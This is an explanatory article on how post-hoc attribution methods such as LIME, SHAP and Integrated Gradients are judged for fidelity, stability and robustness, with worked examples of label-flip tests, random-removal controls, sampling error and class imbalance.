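# Fidelity, stability and robustness of post-hoc explanations, and how label-flip tests measure fidelity

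## What post-hoc explanations are and what the three criteria ask of them

A post-hoc explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure for finding which parts of an input drove a trained machine-learning model's output. The model is usually a classifier. It takes in a list of features (the fields of a form, the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph), computes a probability for each class, and outputs the most probable one, its predicted class. Training sets the internal numbers used in this computation, but a deep network has millions of them, and inspecting them one by one doesn't show why the model made a particular prediction. The explainer is applied after training, hence "post hoc", and doesn't change the model. It explains a single prediction, usually with an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed.

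US creditors who turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). As an example, an invented lender uses a model with only three features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 0.1.

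| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income, in thousands | +0.05 | 40 | 50 |
| Debt as a percentage of income | −0.08 | 45 | 25 |
| Years in current job | +0.10 | 8 | 6 |

The average applicant scores 1.0, which the logistic function converts to a 73% probability of the class "approve". This applicant scores −0.9, which converts to 29%, so the predicted class is "refuse". Which feature was responsible?

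### Three ways to get an attribution

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's output on one input by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes thousands of copies with random parts switched off, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original input. The surrogate is a linear model with a small number of features, fitted to these weighted results, and its coefficients are the attribution. It only has to approximate the original model near that one input, but sometimes it can't. For example, if a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no choice of patches to switch on or off can express that rule.

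SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. That change can depend on which features have already been revealed, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For a linear score with independent features, this average is the feature's weight times its distance from its mean. The applicant's income therefore contributes −0.5, debt −1.6 and job tenure +0.2, which add up to the difference between the average output of 1.0 and the applicant's score of −0.9. Larger models are harder to explain this way because even thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so practical versions use a sample. Most models also cannot run with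 a field missing, so SHAP fills it with values from other data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this decision about what "absent" means to be often the most consequential one in the method.

Gradient methods use derivatives instead of altered copies. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel, which takes one backward pass through the network, and ranked the pixels by the size of the derivative. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot. In the lender's model the derivatives are the weights, so job tenure comes first, at 0.10 per year, ahead of debt at 0.08 per percentage point. If tenure were measured in months, it would come last. Another weakness is that derivatives vanish wherever the model's response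 has levelled off. If income raised the score only up to some ceiling, an applicant above the ceiling would get an income score of zero, however much the income had helped. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. This method adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a neutral starting input, such as a black image, to the actual input. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two inputs.

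These procedures compute different quantities, so their explanations can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone choosing among the methods needs a way to judge an attribution.

### Fidelity, stability and robustness

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on. It can be tested by changing features and measuring how the model's output changes. For the refused applicant, SHAP ranked debt first. Resetting debt to the average of 25 raises the score to 0.7 and the approval probability to 67%, which turns the refusal into an approval. Resetting income instead raises the probability only to 40%, and resetting job tenure lowers it slightly, to 25%. These results support the SHAP ranking and contradict the raw gradient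 ranking, which put tenure first. Label-flip tests repeat this process over many inputs and count how often the predicted class changes.

Stability is how closely an explainer's results agree when it is run repeatedly on the same model and the same applicant. A plain gradient is the same every time, but LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP draw random numbers, so their explanations can vary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) treats this variation as a question of how far down the feature ranking a reader can trust the order. SHAP needs no sampling with three features, but with thirty, one run might list debt and then income, and the next debt and then job tenure. The second reason in the refusal letter would then depend on a random seed.

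An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly. If the applicant earned 40,100 instead of 40,000, SHAP's score for income would move from −0.5 to −0.495, which is acceptably small. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations, because an explanation that holds for one input but not for those very close to it gives a false sense of understanding.

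Robustness is the criterion most open to dispute, because the model's own behaviour may change abruptly. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits first on one feature, sending inputs with the values 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, where the predictions may depend on entirely different features. A correct explainer should then give very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs, and penalising it for this would mean penalising it for being faithful. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves and say the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer tracing a fault wants to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones, while someone who hopes to learn about the thing being modelled wants the influences that stay steady across nearby inputs. The second person may reasonably want an explanation that is more robust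 than the model.

Neither stability nor robustness is worth much alone. A program that printed "debt, income, job tenure" for every applicant at every bank would score perfectly on both without using a model. Failing either criterion is more informative than meeting it. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) reason in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* that if one input can yield several very different explanations, any single one is unlikely to be right.

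### The same words for different things

Research papers don't use these terms consistently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collects 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. It distinguishes the same three criteria but calls robustness "continuity" and stability "consistency". Eighteen of the groups measure fidelity directly, and only two measure consistency.

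The most common synonym for fidelity is "faithfulness", and Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors also call it "completeness". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found "accountability", "descriptive accuracy" and "transparency" used for roughly the same idea, and in one case "robustness".

"Fidelity" has a second meaning that can mislead. LIME's surrogate is itself a small predictor, and Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" to mean how closely its outputs match the classifier's. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) reports this as R-squared, a measure of how well a fitted line accounts for a set of points, where 1 is a perfect fit and a value near 0 means that the explanation is unreliable. *OptiLIME* (2020) calls the same statistic "adherence". *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan,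 Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adopts a distinction from earlier work between external fidelity, which is agreement between the surrogate's decisions and the model's, and internal fidelity, which is agreement in how they reach those decisions. R-squared leaves out internal fidelity. Suppose the lender's form asks for both monthly and annual income, and the model reads only the annual figure. A surrogate built on the monthly figure could agree with the model on every real applicant while listing a field that the model ignores. A low R-squared is therefore good reason to discard a LIME explanation, but a high one does not establish that the model relies on the features listed.

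"Stability" is used less consistently. Conti and colleagues, *OptiLIME* and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) all use it for agreement across repeated runs. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use it for resistance to tiny changes in the input, which is robustness. Dai and colleagues do the same and, like Dembinsky and colleagues, reserve "consistency" for repeated runs. Velmurugan and colleagues define stability over "similar or identical" inputs, which would cover both ideas, but measure it by explaining each input ten times, which covers only repeated runs. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) tests for changes in the model's prediction instead of the explanation. It treats an explanation as a set of features to keep and calls it stable if adding a few more leaves the prediction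 unchanged, which is closer to a test of fidelity. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) concluded that researchers who study changes to the input broadly agree on the idea but have no agreed name for it. A statement such as "SHAP is more stable than LIME" therefore means little without knowing what the experimenters varied.

### Convincing explanations and accurate models

An explanation can satisfy its readers and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and want researchers to evaluate it separately from fidelity. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the model's reasons.

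Measuring whether people make better decisions with explanations than without them doesn't establish fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

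Fidelity is also separate from the model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The explanation looked absurd because the model relied on words unrelated to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

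In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in front of snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An explainer that highlighted the animals' faces would have looked better but hidden the classifier's reliance on snow from the students.

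The students had an advantage because the flaw in their experiment was planted. Ordinarily, as Dembinsky and colleagues observe, a person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explainer has failed or the model is flawed. A sensible-looking explanation can also mislead, because a failed explainer can hide a flaw in the model.

### Why there is usually no answer key

For most models, nobody has a correct list of the features the model relied on, so an attribution cannot be graded against one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot write such a list, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A list of the features a person would have used is easy to get, but comparing an attribution with it measures plausibility rather than fidelity. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that could separate errors caused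 by altered data, by the model and by the attribution method. They found none and turned to mathematical axioms instead.

Very simple models are a partial exception. When a model has readable weights, as a logistic regression does, Dai and colleagues compare attributions with those true weights. Velmurugan and colleagues caution that an explanation method that succeeds on such a model may not succeed on a more complex one. Even knowing a model's full formula does not always settle which attribution is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The first number rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it limits the output. SHAP averages over the orders in which the numbers can change, and gives each number half the credit because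 the output cannot rise until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

Ribeiro and colleagues remark that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful an explainer is, and for which models and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

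That leaves indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the concept of faithfulness, which doesn't specify exactly what an explanation should get right. A second invented lender shows how tests can disagree. Its model approves anyone who has either a high salary or a guarantor, and one applicant has both. An explanation lists only the salary. A deletion test removes the top-ranked features and keeps the rest. With the salary removed, the guarantor still secures the loan, so the explanation fails. A retention test keeps only the top-ranked features. The salary alone also secures the loan, so the same explanation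 passes.

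## How label-flip tests measure fidelity

A label-flip test runs the deletion test on many inputs. A model that relied on certain features should often predict a different class without them, so frequent changes are evidence that the explainer found the right ones. ("Label flipping" is also the name of an unrelated attack, in which someone corrupts training data by changing its labels.)

### The procedure

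The tester first chooses k, the number of features to remove, and then works through these steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record the predicted class.
2. Run the explainer on that prediction to get an attribution.
3. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Put a replacement value in place of each of the top k features, and leave the rest alone.
5. Run the model on the altered input and compare the new predicted class with the recorded one.
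6. Repeat for all N inputs and divide the number of changed classes by N.

In symbols, with c(x) for the class that the model predicts on input x:

label-flip rate at k = (1/N) × Σ 1{ c(xᵢ) ≠ c(xᵢ without its top k features) }

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. If 60 of 200 predictions change, the rate is 30%. A higher rate counts as evidence that the explainer is faithful.

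Two of these steps involve a choice. Words can be ranked by their signed scores or by the scores' absolute values. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) ranks them by absolute SHAP value, so a word that counted strongly against the predicted class can be in the top k. Removing that word raises the model's confidence in its original prediction, which makes the label less likely to flip even though the explanation was right.

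The value that replaces a removed feature matters more. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) compared 20 explainers on a neural network that recognises the domain names malware generates to contact its operators. They deleted between one and ten characters or overwrote them with a padding symbol, and tracked the network's score for the original class. Deletion shortens the name, and length affects the network's score. Padding preserves the length but produces a kind of name that was absent from the training data. Integrated Gradients ranked first with deletion and seventh with padding, while another explainer, Deep Taylor, fell from second to twelfth. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that explainer rankings on deletion tests are highly sensitive to the replacement value. Part of the difficulty is that an altered input may be unlike anything in the training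 data, so the label may flip because the input is unusual rather than because a feature is missing.

### A worked example

An example model has three features, a, b and c, and computes the score 2.0a + 1.5b + 0.5c − 1.0. It predicts the positive class when the score is above zero, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. Removing a feature sets it to 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the features add 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 to the score, so a correct explanation ranks them a, b, c.

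| Features removed | Score | Probability of positive | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.95 | Positive |
| a | 1.0 | 0.73 | Positive |
| a and b | −0.5 | 0.38 | Negative |

The prediction stays the same when the most important feature is removed and flips only when b is removed too. The input (1, 0, 0) scores 1.0 entirely because of a, so a correct explanation ranks a first. Removing a alone lowers the score to −1.0 and flips the prediction.

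The explanation is correct for both inputs, but with k = 1 one counts as a success and the other as a failure. This is because they lie at different distances from the decision boundary, where the score is zero and the predicted class changes. A flip rate therefore depends on how far the test inputs are from the boundary as well as on the explainer. Rates for two explainers are comparable when both are tested on the same model and inputs, because the distances are the same. If the rate is 40% on one model and 25% on another, the difference may be due only to the second model's greater confidence.

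Sometimes removing features cannot change the label, even when the model depends on them. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value, the difference can only be 0, 1 or −1, so the output stays at 0 whichever features are removed. The model depends on x₁, since raising it to 3 would change the output, and ignores x₃, but the deletion test gives the same result for both.

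### Other ways of counting flips

A low flip rate is better in a retention test, because the top k features alone should preserve the prediction. In the worked example, keeping only a gives (1, 1, 1) a score of 1.0 and the class stays positive, while keeping only c gives −0.5 and the class flips. But keeping only b gives 0.5, so the class also stays positive, and an explanation that wrongly ranked b first would do as well as the correct one.

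Researchers who work on text often remove tokens (words or pieces of words) in ranked order until the prediction flips, rather than fixing k, and record the fraction of tokens removed. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call this measure DFFOT, for "decision flip, fraction of tokens", and credit it to Serrano and Smith. A lower score is better, and an input whose prediction never flips scores 1. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 2/3 and (1, 0, 0) scores 1/3. DFFOT still misses some errors in the ranking. For example, the wrong order b, a, c also flips the prediction for (1, 1, 1) after two removals, so it scores 2/3, the same as the correct order.

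A variant that takes less compute removes only the top-ranked token and records whether the class changes. It needs one extra run of the model per input, but removing one token is rarely enough to flip the class. Chan and colleagues report that for recent explainers the prediction flips at most 14% of the time. On (1, 1, 1) no single removal flips the class, so every possible explanation of that prediction gets the same failing score.

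Graph neural networks have their own names for these tests. Such a network takes in a set of nodes joined by edges, for example the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the explainer marks the important ones. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, give the accuracy form of a measure called Fidelity+ as

Fidelity+ = (1/N) × Σ ( 1{c(Gᵢ) = yᵢ} − 1{c(Gᵢ without the marked parts) = yᵢ} )

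where Gᵢ is a graph and yᵢ is the network's original prediction for it. With that choice of yᵢ the first term is always 1, and the formula reduces to the label-flip rate. Fidelity− is the retention version, in which the second term uses a graph containing only the marked parts.

If y is the true label instead, the formula measures the drop in the model's accuracy, and flips can cancel. Suppose a model with two classes gets 80 of 100 inputs right. After removal, 30 of the right answers become wrong and 10 of the wrong ones become right. The flip rate is 40%, but accuracy falls only from 80% to 60%, so the formula gives 20%. All 40 flips are evidence that the model relied on the removed features. An explanation is meant to account for the model's mistakes too, so the original prediction is the better reference for fidelity.

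### Flips compared with changes in probability

A label-flip test records only whether the prediction crossed the decision boundary. With two classes, a drop in the original label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. Many researchers measure the change in probability instead.

The most common pair of measures comes from DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class when the top features are removed, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top features are kept, and a small drop is good. Chan and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, so the result doesn't depend on a single k. For the input (1, 1, 1), removing a gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22, while removing b gives only 0.13. Comprehensiveness therefore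 distinguishes the right ranking from the wrong one on this input, which the flip count at k = 1 and DFFOT both fail to do.

A deletion curve plots the model's output as features are removed one at a time in ranked order. The faster the curve falls, the better the explanation, and the area under the curve summarizes the result as a single number. An insertion curve starts from an input with every feature replaced and restores the features in ranked order. Both curves also work for models that don't output a label. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies them to a model that predicts sales figures, tracking how far the forecast moves from its original value.

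Descriptive accuracy is a related measure. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the model's score for the original class after setting the k most relevant features to zero. Despite the name, it isn't the share of correct predictions. Subtracting it from the original score gives the comprehensiveness at that k, so a low descriptive accuracy is a good result.

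Changes in probability still depend partly on an input's distance from the decision boundary. In the worked example, feature a adds 2.0 to the score of both inputs. Removing it lowers the probability by only 0.22 for (1, 1, 1) but by 0.46 for (1, 0, 0), because the logistic curve is nearly flat for confident predictions. The change in raw score is 2.0 for both. Probability also doesn't help with Chen and colleagues' model, which outputs only 0 or 1.

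Chan and colleagues tested how well the measures distinguish a real explanation from a meaningless one. They used two text classifiers, one based on the language model BERT and the other a smaller convolutional network, and three datasets of film reviews and news stories. For each combination of classifier and dataset, they drew 8,000 pairs of explanations. One explanation in each pair came from an established method such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and the other assigned random scores to the words. The table gives the share of pairs in which each measure ranked the real explanation above the random one, averaged over the datasets, along with the average number of model runs per explanation.

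| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip after removing the top token | 8% | 10% | 1 |
| DFFOT | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |

The 8% is below the 50% expected from a coin toss because most of those pairs are ties, in which neither explanation flipped the prediction and the measure ranked neither higher. DFFOT has fewer ties but still scores lower than both probability measures, and it takes about eight times as much computation. One reason Chan and colleagues give for the lower score is that DFFOT also depends on which class the model predicts when the input is empty. Their comparison assumes that the established methods usually beat random scores, which is plausible on average but may not hold for every method or model.

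These results favour probability measures for choosing between explainers, but flip counts have two advantages. They work on systems that return only a class, and they measure changes in the decision itself. For a refused applicant, knowing which features would reverse the refusal if changed is more useful than knowing which ones moved the probability by four points.

### Choosing k

A good k is large enough for some predictions to flip and small enough that the ranking still matters. The two inputs in the worked example show both limits. "Random" below means the expected flip rate when the tester picks the k features by chance.

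| k | Flip rate, correct ranking | Flip rate, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 33 points |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

At k = 3 nothing is left of either input, and every ranking gets a perfect score. (Had the model originally called the inputs negative, none would have flipped, which is one way that class effects enter the rate.)

The same convergence seems to occur in a real audit. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports fidelity scores for SHAP and LIME with the top k features removed, at five values of k from 3 to 82. On a neural network, LIME scored 0.984 and SHAP 0.839 at k = 3. At k = 82 the scores were 0.734 and 0.735, probably because the two explainers were removing nearly the same features. Testing only at k = 82 would have made them look equally good. On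 a tree-based XGBoost model, both scored about 0.62 at every k, so no choice of k would have separated them. Testing at several values of k is therefore much more informative than testing at one.

Label-flip tests should also remove the same percentage of features for every explainer, as Yuan and colleagues recommend. Some explainers mark a handful of features and others mark half the input, and those that mark more will flip more predictions simply because more of the input is removed.

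The problem can also arise in tests that don't set k explicitly. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examine "soft" tests for language models, which keep each word at random with a probability equal to its attribution score. An explainer that assigns high scores keeps more words and can do well for that reason alone. Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target and every explainer keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.16, which lowers the average to 0.4 without changing the order of the words.

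### The random-removal control

A flip rate means little without a baseline for how many predictions would have flipped anyway. The random-removal control provides this baseline by repeating the test with k features chosen at random, using the same inputs and replacement value.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used the control on models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by truck or ship. The data covered 5,964 shipments with 47 features. They trained six models, from logistic regression to a random forest, and explained them in 20 replications with different random splits of the data. They then set the top five features to their training averages and compared the effect with the effect of removing features in 20 random orders.

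| Features removed | Predictions flipped | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 22.5% | 18.3 points |
| Top five by LIME | 17.8% | 16.3 points |
| Five at random | 5.2% | 4.7 points |

Removing the five features that SHAP ranked most important flipped 22.5% of predictions, 17 percentage points more than the random control. Without that control, a reader might have taken 22.5% for a poor result, because more than three-quarters of the predictions did not change.

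Balfaqih and Arief also checked whether replacing features with their averages had affected the result. Of the 47 features, 43 are yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the destination is Nigeria, and no real shipment has a value like 0.13 for one of these. They ran the test again with values drawn at random from the training data, which keeps every indicator at 0 or 1. The probability changed by 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random removal, so the impossible averages do not explain the advantage over chance.

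This result is less impressive than the fourfold ratio suggests, because a random draw of five features hardly changes the input. There are 38 destination indicators and each shipment has one destination, so the draw mostly picks indicators that are already zero. An explainer could beat that control by always naming the weight, the quantity and the destination. Beating the control shows that an explainer has found something the model uses, but it may not have found the most important features.

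Some explainers do little or no better than removing parts of the graph at random. Yuan and colleagues tested this with the probability form of Fidelity+, removing about 30% of each graph. On a dataset of film-review sentences converted to graphs, random removal lowered the predicted probability by 0.092 on average. Removing the parts chosen by the explainer GNNExplainer lowered it by 0.095, and removing those chosen by another explainer, SubgraphX, lowered it by 0.315. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, GNNExplainer scored 0.106, below the 0.121 for random removal. The random control also identifies datasets on which removing almost any part of a graph lowers the probability sharply. On one set of artificial graphs, random removal lowered it by 0.490, almost the same as GNNExplainer's 0.497, a score that would have been excellent on the film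 reviews.

### Sampling error

A flip rate is a proportion estimated from a sample, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N) for a rate p measured on N independent inputs. If the label flips on 40% of 200 inputs, the margin is about 7 percentage points, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 33% to 47%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

Comparisons between explainers can be more precise than this, because both usually run on the same inputs. Only the inputs on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose explainer A flips 80 of 200 predictions and explainer B flips 70, a difference of 5 points. If A flips 15 that B misses and B flips 5 that A misses, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, and A is probably better. If those counts are 40 and 30, the flip rates are the same but the margin is about 8 points, so it is unclear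 which is better. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the two percentages.

Resampling can also show how much the rate varies, without a formula. The tester draws inputs from the sample with replacement, recomputes the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) does this 10,000 times for a quantity also named "flip rate", but there a flip means that an explanation's top-ranked word changed after a disturbance to the text. This rate measures robustness, so its percentages are not comparable with label-flip rates.

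Small samples can be enough when the effect is large. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* uses 30 sales histories drawn at random from 174,685, computes the gap between the ranked and random deletion curves for each, and tests whether the average gap differs from zero. The ranked order did clearly better than the random order. Thirty cases would be far too few to tell apart two explainers that both beat chance by similar amounts.

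Random removal has sampling error, since one draw of five features may include an important one. In the freight study, the probability change had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across individual random orders, which is large relative to the average change of 5.9 points. This is why Balfaqih and Arief averaged over 20 orders. The SHAP ranking also beat every one of the 20 in all 120 combinations of model and replication.

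### Flip tests in computer security

Computer security adopted these tests early. An analyst who receives a malware alert has to decide what to do about it, and a list of features that the detector didn't use wastes the analyst's time. *LEMNA* (2018) introduced an explainer for security classifiers together with three tests of it:

- In the deduction test, the researchers removed the highlighted features from a sample. The prediction should change.
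- In the augmentation test, they copied the highlighted features into a sample of another class. That sample should move to the first sample's class.
- In the synthetic test, they built artificial samples around the highlighted features. These should receive the original class.

Each test measures the positive classification rate, the share of altered samples that the model assigns to the original class. In the deduction test, this is 100% minus the label-flip rate. Removing the five features that LEMNA ranked highest lowered the positive classification rate to 25% or less, so at least three-quarters of the predictions flipped. The synthetic test is a form of retention test. The augmentation test measures whether the features still influence the prediction when they are placed in a different sample, which neither deletion nor retention tests cover.

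Warnecke and colleagues then compared LEMNA with five other explainers on four rebuilt security systems. Drebin+ detects Android malware from an app's permissions and similar properties, while DAMD uses the app's raw instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker finds vulnerabilities in source code. They removed the most relevant features step by step, by setting them to zero or, in DAMD, by substituting an instruction that does nothing. The table gives the area under the descriptive accuracy curve, where lower is better. LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards through the network's layers while keeping its total constant.

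| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated Gradients did best on three systems and slightly worse than LIME on the fourth. Integrated Gradients and LRP have an advantage because they can use the network's internal weights, whereas LIME, LEMNA and SHAP use only inputs and outputs. The differences are largest on DAMD, whose inputs can exceed 500,000 instructions. Removing the features that LEMNA ranked highest on DAMD barely changed the model's score.

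LEMNA's result on Mimicus+ is the most surprising, because Warnecke and colleagues based that system on the PDF detector from the LEMNA research. LEMNA fits a mixture of several linear models, while LIME fits only one. LEMNA's designers intended the mixture to follow a security classifier's boundary more closely, but LIME did better, scoring 0.257 to LEMNA's 0.405. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because the LEMNA study counted flips after five removals, while Warnecke and colleagues averaged a score over many. They also used their own version of LEMNA, with 500 altered copies per explanation. Still, a high flip rate in the study that introduces an explainer is weak evidence that it will outperform other explainers elsewhere.

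The three LEMNA tests remain in use. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) applied them to XSEC, a network that produces an explanation as it makes each prediction. XSEC compares selected features of an input with learned examples of each class, called prototypes, and scores features by the prototypes they match. The five datasets covered PDF malware, phishing websites, network intrusions, Windows malware families and types of network attack, and each had 10,000 to 20,000 samples and 38 to 135 features. The researchers replaced features with random values instead of zeros and varied how many features they altered.

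XSEC did best in the synthetic test on PDF malware, network intrusions and network attacks, and in the augmentation test on network intrusions. It consistently beat LIME and SHAP across the tests. LEMNA could be tested on only three of the datasets because it handles only two classes at a time. Occlusion, a simple post-hoc method, did best in the deduction test, which corresponds to the label-flip rate, while XSEC was comparable to the rest.

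These rankings need some caution because flip rates depend on the model as well as on the quality of the explanation. XSEC explains its own predictions, and two of its competitors are also separate networks with built-in explanations. As in the worked example, their flip rates differ partly because inputs lie at different distances from each network's decision boundary. Occlusion wins because it scores a feature by altering it and recording how much the output changes, which is almost the same operation as the deduction test.

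## How class imbalance distorts label-flip rates

Many of the classifiers that people want explained detect rare events, such as fraud, disease or machine faults, which may account for one case in fifty or fewer. On such data, a label-flip rate can favour the wrong explainer for any of three reasons. The test sample may hold so few cases of the rare class that they barely affect the average. The model may have learned from unbalanced training data to predict the common class unless the evidence for the rare one is strong. Or the model may associate the replacement value with one class, so that removing any features at all pushes an input towards that class, which can happen even when the classes are the same size.

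### The mix of classes in the test sample

With two classes, the overall flip rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = π × (rate on positives) + (1 − π) × (rate on negatives)

Here π is the share of test inputs that the model predicts to be positive. Inputs have to be grouped by predicted class, because a flip is a change from the prediction. Grouping by true label would put misclassified inputs in the wrong group.

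The table compares two invented explainers, A and B.

| Explainer | Positives flipped | Negatives flipped | Overall, 50% positives | Overall, 2% positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 41% | 3.6% |
| B | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 5.7% |

A has a much higher flip rate than B on the balanced sample and a lower one on the unbalanced sample, although neither explainer has changed. The order switches at about 7% positives, where 0.80π + 0.02(1 − π) equals 0.40π + 0.05(1 − π). A bank that tested both on an ordinary day's payments would choose B, but A is the better choice if the bank needs to explain the payments it blocked as fraudulent.

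Having few positives makes this worse. A random sample of 500 payments with 2% positives contains 10 positives. If A flips 8 of them, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 94%. (This is the Wilson interval, which suits small samples. The simpler margin-of-error formula would put the upper limit at 105%.) If A also flips 10 of the 490 negatives, the overall rate is 18 in 500, or 3.6%. Its margin is less than 2 points because it is almost entirely based on negatives, so it hides the uncertainty about the positives. Reducing the margin for the positives to 7 points would take about 125 positives, or about 6,300 randomly drawn payments.

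Real datasets can be just as imbalanced. Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, studied a network that predicts frost damage in Poland from weather records. Their test set, drawn from fifteen years of data, had about 30,000 cases without frost and 300 with it. The network's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 1.00 on the common class and 0.51 on frost. They argue for evaluating explanations of the rare class separately. In their robustness tests, random noise also moved the frost cases further from realistic data than it did the others.

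### What a model learns from unbalanced training data

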